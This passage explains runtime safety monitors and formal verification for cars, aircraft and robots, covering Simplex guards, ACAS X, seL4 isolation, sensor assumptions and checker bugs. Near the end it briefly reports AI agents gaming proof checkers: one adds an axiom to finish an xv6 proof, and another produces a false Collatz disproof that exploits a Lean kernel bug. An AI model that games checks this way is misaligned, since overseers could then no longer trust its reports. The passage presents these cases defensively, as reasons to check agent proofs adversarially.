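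The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One controller slowed down in time and never triggered the monitor. A second, deliberately faulty controller accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, so the monitor did not prevent ordinary driving.

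VeriPhy's motion check tests only the condition that the safety proof uses, which is roughly that the distance to the obstacle has not shrunk faster than the robot's speed alone could cause. This condition is weaker than requiring the distance to match an exact prediction. Using it avoided excessive false alarms, and the monitor still detected obstacles that moved towards the robot.

No guarantee applies after such an alarm, because the model excludes moving obstacles. The guard's verified loop ends, and unverified code takes over on a best-effort basis. The VeriPhy paper is inconsistent about what happened next in simulation. Its text reports that the fallback kept the robot safe, but a caption describes collisions.

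The tests show that verified code can be fast and precise enough for a slow robot with a two-line control rule. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, reports that the team also tested generated code in the simulator AirSim and later rebuilt the method on a different logical foundation to cover more kinds of model.

### One proof for every Simplex guard

VeriPhy needs a new safety proof for each model. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a theorem about the Simplex pattern itself. They used PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, to which they had added differential dynamic logic. The theorem leaves three conditions open for the engineer to fill in. S is the safety property, M is the condition under which the unverified controller may stay in charge, and G is a condition from which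 the fallback can keep the plant safe. The engineer then has to prove three things:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does at least one of M and G.
2. If S holds and the unverified controller runs with M checked often enough, S stays true, and at least one of M and G is true whenever it stops.
3. If G holds, S stays true for as long as the fallback runs.

The theorem then guarantees that S holds for the whole system, as long as the monitor tests M at least as often as the second proof assumes. The unverified controller appears only in the second statement, whose proof can treat it as a black box with known limits on its output.

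Slagel and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that must stop before a wall. They assume only that its controller has a maximum acceleration. G is the condition that the vehicle has used at most half the available distance and is slow enough to stop within the other half. They did not discover how often the monitor had to check until they tried to prove the second statement. An engineer who had only tested the design might have picked too long an interval between checks.

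Slagel and colleagues do not discuss the difficulties of deploying such a guard on an industrial system. One difficulty is that nobody designs the controller there to fit the proof.

### Testing an aircraft system against proved regions

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners, from the same family as the ACAS Xu system that the neural networks imitate. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace the system that large passenger aircraft carried. It tells pilots to change their vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It chooses an advisory by looking up scores in a large table. An optimisation program calculated those scores in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

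In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) considered it infeasible to verify each entry in the ACAS X table separately. They also could not prove that ACAS X prevents every collision, because no advisory helps two aircraft that are already too close. So they asked only from which positions and speeds following each advisory keeps the aircraft apart.

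The two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Suppose the pilot receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the simplest model, the pilot responds at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so the aircraft flies on or above a path that is first a parabola and then a straight line. The other aircraft is in the safe region if it stays below or to the side of the danger zone around every point on that path. Further models add a delay of several seconds before the pilot responds.

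The quantifiers were a problem here too, because a condition on "every point on the path" is convenient in a proof but slow to check billions of times. The formulas had up to 18 variables, too many for automatic quantifier removal to finish in a reasonable time, so Jeannin and colleagues wrote the boundaries of the safe regions by hand as explicit inequalities. They then used KeYmaera X to prove these equivalent to the original definition.

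In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then compared the regions with version 13 of the table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a disagreement when the table's advisory failed the proved condition but another advisory would have satisfied it.

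The first condition required an advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Jeannin and colleagues applied it to the 196 billion combinations with no earlier alert in force and found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion disagreements, or nearly 8%, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction, to avoid alarming the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary.

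They therefore proved a second, looser condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one could still prevent a collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million disagreements. No available advisory met the condition in a further 11 to 14 billion combinations.

In some of the disagreements, the table's advice was bad. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet above and 4,000 feet ahead, descends towards it. If neither changes course, they pass with more than 500 feet between them vertically. The table's advice to the climbing pilot is "do not climb". If that pilot levels off and receives no further instruction, the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically as they meet. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

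Another case failed even the looser condition. Both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and the upper one is descending faster. The table's instruction to the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent at 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest later instruction to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to escape, and under the assumed delays it is too late to climb. An immediate instruction to climb would have prevented the conflict.

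The study did not prove ACAS X safe, and a disagreement does not always mean danger. The model assumes perfect sensors and straight horizontal flight, and the looser condition still rejects some advisories that would work. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. But the proved regions do not depend on how the table was made, so engineers can reuse them for a new version. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer returned to the system in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022), using a logic for games that can represent an opponent's choices.

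### Why the guard needs isolation

Jeannin and colleagues examined the table before flight, whereas a monitor checks the controller during operation, often on the same computer. The VeriPhy proof assumes that the unverified controller can't change the monitor's memory. Without protection, one stray write could change the stored braking strength B from 6 to 60. The monitor would then calculate that a car at 20 m/s needs 3.3 metres to stop instead of 33.

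The monitor needs processor time as well as memory protection. If the neural network occupies the processor for a second, a monitor designed to run every tenth of a second misses several checks while the last approved command stays in effect. The system has to reserve time for the monitor, and engineers have to show that the monitor always finishes within that time. A separate processor makes this easier. A car's brakes could also be designed to engage whenever no approved command arrives in time.

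The third requirement, taken from Anderson's reference monitor, is that no command may bypass the monitor. This also rules out indirect routes, such as a diagnostic program that accepts commands from the network and passes them to the brakes.

The seL4 microkernel, whose proof took about 20 person-years by hand, can enforce much of this. A program running on it can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, which is a record of that right that the program cannot alter directly. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes further proofs that no program can acquire rights or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows. Researchers also calculated upper bounds on how long the kernel's operations take. The guard's time slot still depends on how engineers configure the schedule and on how long the guard itself takes.

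A realistic system has tens of thousands of these records and the objects they refer to, so configuring it by hand would be error-prone. A tool called CAmkES generates the configuration from a diagram of components and permitted connections, along with a proof that the configuration matches the diagram.

### The helicopter that flew under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

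The helicopter had two main computers. A flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors, and a mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. All the mission software was one large application on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could expose everything else on that computer, including the link to the flight computer.

Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, in stages. They first put the whole application inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the application into several isolated parts. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including those for encryption and communication with the ground, as small separate programs in a language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software, which could still have flaws, stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.

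The isolation meant the camera software could send data to the mission software but could not reach the flight computer. The mission software checked the data before using it. In a simplified version of the design for a small quadcopter, one trusted component decrypts messages from the ground and checks that they are genuine. Only this component is connected to the link to the flight computer.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attackers knew all the code and had full control of the camera's virtual machine from the start. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

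This single flight was a hard test of isolation because the attackers did not have to break into the camera software first. It did not test a Simplex guard, since the flight computer would still have carried out a genuine but dangerous command from the ground. The engineers also had no single proof covering the whole helicopter, and they relied on an informal argument to connect the kernel's proofs to the security of the mission computer.

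*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also states that formal verification was not ready for all the software on such a vehicle. That judgement predates the AI-written proofs of 2026, which make it realistic to verify more of the helicopter's ordinary software. Isolation would still be useful for components such as image recognition, which have no adequate specification.

### Joining separate proofs

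The car now has several proofs, about the braking rule, the machine code and the kernel, made with different tools and perhaps by different teams. Assume–guarantee contracts are a way of combining them. Each component's contract states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. These are simplified contracts for the car:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
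| Kernel | the processor works as described | only the guard can change its memory or command the brakes; the guard runs every 0.1 seconds |
| Sensor software | the sensor works within its limits | each reading is correct and arrives on time |
| Monitor | correct readings, a check every 0.1 seconds, protected memory | the car can still stop at the next check |
| Fallback | the car can still stop, and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² | the car does not reach the lorry |

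To join the proofs, engineers show that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a stated fact about the world. They don't need to look inside the components again. The proof about the monitor still holds if someone replaces the kernel with another that has the same contract. The NASA theorem has this form too: the fallback assumes G, and the second statement guarantees that G holds when the monitor switches.

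A small mismatch can invalidate the result even if every individual proof is correct. Suppose the monitor's rule assumes a check every 0.1 seconds, but the kernel guarantees one only every 0.2 seconds. When the car is 37 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 m/s, the monitor allows full acceleration because its rule requires only 36.4 metres. After 0.2 seconds the car is 32.9 metres from the lorry at 20.6 m/s, and it needs 35.4 metres to stop. The bug that agents found when they combined their proofs about xv6 was also a mismatch, because two routines each assumed sole ownership of the same queue.

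Proofs need special care when two components' guarantees each assume the other. Suppose the monitor is guaranteed to finish on time if its readings arrive on time, and the sensor software is guaranteed to deliver readings on time if the monitor finishes on time. Both guarantees hold even if both components are late from the start, so they don't prove that either is on time. The proof becomes valid if both components start correctly and each one's behaviour at one step depends only on the other's at earlier steps. Induction then shows that both stay on time.

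Software cannot guarantee some of the assumptions in the table. A kernel can guarantee that the braking command reaches the brakes, but not that the brakes will deliver 6 m/s² on a wet road.

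## What a proof takes for granted: specifications, models, sensors and tools

Suppose rain has cut the car's braking to 4 m/s², while the proof still assumes 6. The car is 36.4 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s, so the monitor lets the network accelerate fully for one more tenth of a second. At the next check, the car is 34.4 metres away and travelling at 20.3 m/s. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car now needs 51.5 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). The monitor worked as proved, and the theorem is still true, because it is about a car that brakes at 6 m/s².

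Besides this model of the car, the guarantee relies on the sensors, on a specification that captures what people want, and on the program that checked the proof. Engineers can get any of these wrong without seeing an error message.

### Braking on a wet road

Mitsch and Platzer's model monitor would detect the rain, as it would ice, because the car slows too little in the first tenth of a second of full braking. By then, however, the car needs 49.5 metres to stop and has only 32.4 left.

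Gentle braking earlier in the drive would not have revealed the error, because tyres that can deliver 4 m/s² can also deliver 2 m/s², as the model predicts. The model is wrong only about hard braking, which the car has not yet done. Comparing the car's motion with the model gives early warning of errors that affect ordinary driving, such as an omitted headwind, but not of a limit that matters only in an emergency.

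The simplest remedy is to assume weaker brakes from the start. At 20 m/s, with ten checks a second, the braking rule then requires these distances:

| Braking the proof assumes | Distance at which the monitor intervenes |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 36.4 m |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 53.5 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 208 m |

A guard that always allowed for ice would hardly let the car drive in traffic. Engineers can limit the guarantee to dry roads, or have the guard adjust its assumed braking rate to the weather. The second option needs a sensor that measures how slippery the road is, so it replaces an assumption about the car with one about the sensor.

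For some plants, nobody can write equations that cover the dangerous situations. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a neural-network-driven rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, so they gave its monitor limits on speed and on distance to nearby obstacles. Such limits may work well, but without equations nobody can prove that they are strict enough. Trials on the real machine are then the main evidence, and they are worth running even when a proof exists. Jäger and colleagues learned how badly their model handled wheel slip only when their delivery robot left its path.

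### What sensor errors cost

The braking rule uses the car's true distance and speed, but the monitor has only measurements. If engineers know how large the errors can be, the monitor can assume the worst. Suppose the true speed may be up to 0.5 m/s higher than the reading, and the measured distance may exceed the true one by up to 5% plus 10 centimetres. When the sensors report a distance d and a speed v, the monitor should require

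(d − 0.1)/1.05 ≥ D(v + 0.5)

where D is the distance that the braking rule requires at a given speed. At a reported 20 m/s, the speed error raises the threshold from 36.4 to 38.1 metres, and the distance error raises it further to 40.1. Errors in the other direction make the car brake too early, which is usually only a nuisance. It can be much worse when an intervention is itself dangerous, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where automatic software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

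This calculation works only if the sensors detect the lorry. If the neural network that processes the camera images misses it, there is no distance to correct. A detection rate measured on test images cannot rule this out, because it is an average and the network may still miss the next lorry. A bound would have to state which obstacles the network is certain to detect, such as everything above a given height within a given distance. Nobody has found such a condition for a learned detector, because these detectors rely on whatever patterns matched the labels in their training data.

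Missed obstacles are a real concern. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect a large object in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

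### Perception Simplex

Their solution applies the Simplex idea to perception. The network still drives, but a simpler detector also searches for obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If this detector finds something in the car's way that the network missed, the guard brakes.

The simple detector has an easier task than the network. It has to report how far away an object is, within a known error, and which stretch of road the object blocks, but it doesn't have to classify the object as a lorry or a cow.

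The lidar sends out a column of beams at different angles. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points in the column. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm reports an obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues prove when this algorithm must detect an obstacle. If two neighbouring beams hit the back of a lorry, the line between those two points has a slope of 90°. The line from the last point on the road to the lower point on the lorry has a slope of α. Going up the column, the slope therefore changes from 0° to α and then to 90°, so one of these two changes must be at least 45°. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection also depends on the size of α. They show that the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at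 distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar. More distant obstacles must be taller to guarantee detection because the beams spread out.

This condition leads to a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, B the braking strength and L the longest delay before the brakes engage, the car can avoid a stationary obstacle at any speed up to

√((BL)² + 2BD) − BL

In their simulation, B was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 metres high. The speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies that the detector was certain to find the car only within about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

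The value of L looks too optimistic. The longest delays that Bansal and colleagues measured for the detector and the fault check add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

They then hid the obstacle from the network in simulated runs with starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s, in steps of 5. The guard did as well as a car that braked from the first moment when speeds were below the limit, but there were more collisions above it. The fastest speed tested below the limit was 15 m/s, so these runs support the method but can't show exactly where the limit lies.

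Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. The detector handled 7,402 of these correctly, according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two. This is encouraging, but many of the labels mark the same vehicle in successive frames, and the people who judged the doubtful cases had designed the system.

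The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it excludes a car that pulls out of a side road. It also depends on clear air. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would then reach 10 metres in haze, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. In dense fog it would reach one metre, less than the distance at which its lowest beam meets the road, so the method would not work. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that filter noise and group points into objects.

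### Letting the guard use the network's lanes

The simple detector has no lane information, so it may make the car brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the guard lane markings from the network. The guard still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

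They compared the designs in a simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The new guard was therefore much less disruptive, although a completed route took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. In a separate simulation, the guard reported the missed obstacle to the route planner before taking over, and the planner found a way around it in 29 of 39 runs.

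Bansal and colleagues argue that a guard can rely on information from unverified software if neither that information nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. The original guarantee covers the case where only obstacle detection fails, and in that case the lane information is correct. They prove that the guarantee would break if the guard used information from a component that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both the network and the guard.

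The newer guard's drawback is a higher accident risk when the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. The risk is then f₁ with Perception Simplex, the older guard, and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex, the newer one. If f₁ is 10% and the other two are 50%, the risk is 10% with the older guard, 32.5% with the newer one and 55% with no guard.

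How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. In the simulated car, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unusual road surface might make both wrong. Bansal and colleagues compare relying on the lane detection to relying on the brakes, as every guard must. But engineers can measure how well brakes perform, while nobody has an error bound for the kind of network that detects lanes. The newer design is more practical, but I would not treat its guarantee as equally strong.

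### Bugs around verified code

Software that never touches a road has assumptions too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, and then built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of them:

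| Location | Bugs | Detected by the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | 10 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |
| Specification | 2 | 1 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The connecting code often violated an assumption the proof relied on. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server crashed when it received only part of a request. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which caused the server to answer later requests incorrectly.

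A more worrying tool bug could make IronFleet's verification framework accept an incorrect program if an interruption came at the wrong moment. IronFleet's specification also had a gap, which was harder to see. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof would still have held for a server that carried out a duplicated request twice.

Three prototypes are a small sample, but the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, since Fonseca and colleagues found many such bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The faulty parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testers can concentrate on how they handle lost messages, duplicates and disk errors. A car's guard has similar code between its sensors and its monitor, and a message that arrives late or in the wrong units could make even a correct braking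 rule fail.

### Theorems that promise too little

"If P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a theorem with an impossible assumption establishes nothing about Q. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

A typing mistake could easily make the car's model vacuous. The model lets the car move only while the clock t is at most T, the longest time between checks. If an engineer typed t ≥ T instead, the condition would be false at the start, when the clock is zero, and the model would have no run in which the car moves. The statement "after every run, the car has not hit the lorry" would then be true even with the braking rule deleted, and KeYmaera X would accept the proof.

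Engineers can catch this by also proving that the car moves a metre closer to the lorry in at least one run of the model. They can also deliberately break the design, for example by removing the braking rule, and check that the proof fails. DeepMind's researchers tested their Signal specifications in a similar way. These checks might also have exposed the vacuous theorem about power cuts in xv6 sooner.

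People may exploit such gaps deliberately. According to *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, one entrant took over the leaderboard of a verification contest, apparently by proving implications whose assumptions were always false, though the post's author was unsure of the details.

A non-vacuous specification may still omit a harm. Perception Simplex guarantees detection only of obstacles above a chosen height, and a person lying in the road may be lower than the 0.75 metres used in the simulation. Its guard acts only on obstacles the network has missed, so if the network detects a deer and the car hits it anyway, the guard does nothing. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving or stopping in traffic, and the guard can't determine when that is so.

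No prover can produce a complete list of harms. The best available method is to study accidents and near misses and add the harms they reveal, much as Bansal and colleagues chose their problem by reading crash reports. But each addition may conflict with an earlier requirement. For example, a rule that protects the driver behind would limit how hard the fallback may brake for the lorry ahead.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

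The last assumption is that the proof checker is correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

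The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the error in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every inference, mishandled nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simplified copy of its definition. If none of the data fields used a parameter, the copy omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows.

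Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that read one field from a record. The disproof filled the position that Lean did not check with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, and the disproof passed only a week-old version. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

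On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a proof that exploited the bug could also get past comparator, which the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be written to deceive.

This was one of several such discoveries that summer. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, that made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found bugs of this kind in Isabelle, the prover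 used to verify seL4.

An engineer is very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because Lean's normal input stage rejects the faulty definition. Someone has to write a program that passes it directly to the kernel. But an AI agent told to finish a proof may try anything the checker accepts, as the xv6 agent did when it added an axiom. It therefore makes sense to check an agent's proof as if an attacker had written it.

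The best defence is still to use several checkers, as long as they are up to date and independent. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean and Mathlib organisations ran it through independent checkers, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. They also confirmed that the theorem stated in the file was actually the Riemann hypothesis, which no checker can do.

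### Does a small guard assume less?

A guard gives people less to read. The car's safety property is a single inequality and its model fits in three lines, while the console theorem for xv6 depends on thousands of lines of definitions and an even longer processor model. A proof about the guard's machine code needs a processor model too, but the argument for the braking rule is short enough for a person to follow without a computer, so a bug in the checker matters less.

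The guard's remaining assumptions, such as its braking model, are harder to rely on than its assumptions about the processor. Engineers design a processor to match its description, which stays accurate unless the hardware fails. A braking model has to describe roads that weren't designed to match it, and a model that is accurate when the car sets off may become wrong when it starts to rain.

The guard also runs on the same computer as unverified software. Nesti and colleagues point out that the hardware that speeds up neural networks has unpredictable delays, and that programs on one chip compete for its memory. Their design gives the guard a separate virtual machine with its own part of the cache and a reserved share of memory capacity. Engineers have to either trust the software that enforces this separation or prove it correct.

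Verifying the entire driving program would remove some of these worries about shared hardware, but the car would have the same brakes and sensors as a guarded one, so any proof that it avoids the lorry would need the same assumptions about them. AI can help engineers verify the code that reads the lidar and the kernel that runs the guard, but they still have to test the car on a wet road to find out how well it brakes in the rain.

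## Monitors in aircraft and cars: use, results and certification

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots, has the best-documented service record of any safety monitor. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, typically because the pilot has passed out or lost track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force, and the Air Force began using it in late 2014.

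### How Auto GCAS decides

Auto GCAS is a Simplex guard with the pilot as the unverified controller. Its only fallback is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the predicted path touches the margin, the fallback takes over. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

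In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after its student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft had dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. It was less than 3,000 feet above the ground when the system pulled it out, as the instructor in another aircraft was calling on the radio for the third time.

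Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough to make them do it. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller margins and less protection.

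To decide when an automatic takeover would be a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how many seconds remained before it would have been too late to avoid the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over only when less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the takeover does not interrupt deliberate flying.

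### Tested, but not proved

The published evidence for Auto GCAS comes from testing, not formal proof. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative of real emergencies, the chance of a recovery failing would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

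A proof would be difficult. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a simplified model of F-16 ground collision avoidance, unconnected to the real system's code, as a challenge for verification tools. The model has 16 continuous variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10³² points. The equations also change abruptly, for example when the throttle passes 70% and the afterburner starts. Some versions of the problem vary the aerodynamic forces by 40% or more, because the real values depend on what the aircraft is carrying. Heidlauf and colleagues also pose the problem of finding the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the recovery succeeds.

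Like Black-Box Simplex, Auto GCAS predicts one recovery at a time instead of computing that set, but its predictions also depend on an accurate terrain map.

### How many aircraft it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch has said it saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

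Counts differ partly because people disagree about what a save is. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system with a fixed minimum altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed incidents, the software only sounded an alarm, and the pilot recovered the aircraft.

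In 2026 many F-16s still lacked a ground collision avoidance system. That January, a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared over the sea after its pilot had shown signs of disorientation. Chin (2026), in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, reported that 139 of Taiwan's upgraded F-16s did not have the system, and that a Taiwanese general said the US fleet was not fully equipped either.

### A gentler guard on an F-16

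Auto GCAS takes over completely, which suits an unconscious pilot better than one who is deliberately flying near a limit. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails, a guard that intervenes gradually. Like Auto GCAS, it predicts the path of a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the current state and finds the smallest margin along that path.

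A number λ between 0 and 1 then determines the command. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it, and values in between mix the two. The method relies on barrier function theory but does not need the margin's rate of change with respect to each variable, which is slow to calculate for an aircraft with many variables.

Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test scenarios in five flights on a modified F-16. The pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the guard prevented every violation. The team believes this was the first test of a barrier-function controller on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. The theory guarantees safety for a model of the aircraft, while the evidence for the real one comes from these 14 scenarios. A human pilot flew all of them, so they don't show how the guard would work with a neural network flying the aircraft.

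Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone test flights with safety functions that run independently of the unassured autopilot and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, extends NASA's machine-checked theorem to guards that return control after intervening. In one example, a drone moves sideways to let an oncoming drone pass, then resumes its route. The proof requires a check at least every √(2D/A) seconds, where D is the minimum separation and A is the sideways acceleration. For 9 metres and 2 m/s², that is every three seconds. These proofs cover mathematical models of the drones, not their flight software.

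### A neural network that steers on the runway

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, put a guard around a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network looks at camera images and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three independent ways of checking its position:

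- The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line when satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate.
- If both are unavailable, an inertial monitor estimates the position from the aircraft's accelerations.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The guard uses the result to help determine when to return to normal operation after an intervention.

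The guard can order the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Stopping can be hazardous because a stationary aircraft may block a runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the guard can avoid some unnecessary stops.

To test the guard, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi at four in the afternoon, when the shadows fall differently. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but gives no failure rates or number of runs. The demonstration shows that the design can catch an obvious defect, but provides little evidence that it would catch rare ones.

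The engineers used formal specifications to generate the parts that choose a monitor and issue the orders, with a proof that these parts are correct. The monitors use conventional algorithms that engineers can verify by established methods. Cofer asks whether monitors and fallbacks will always be simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably are, because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position without interpreting an image. A car has no equivalent for detecting pedestrians.

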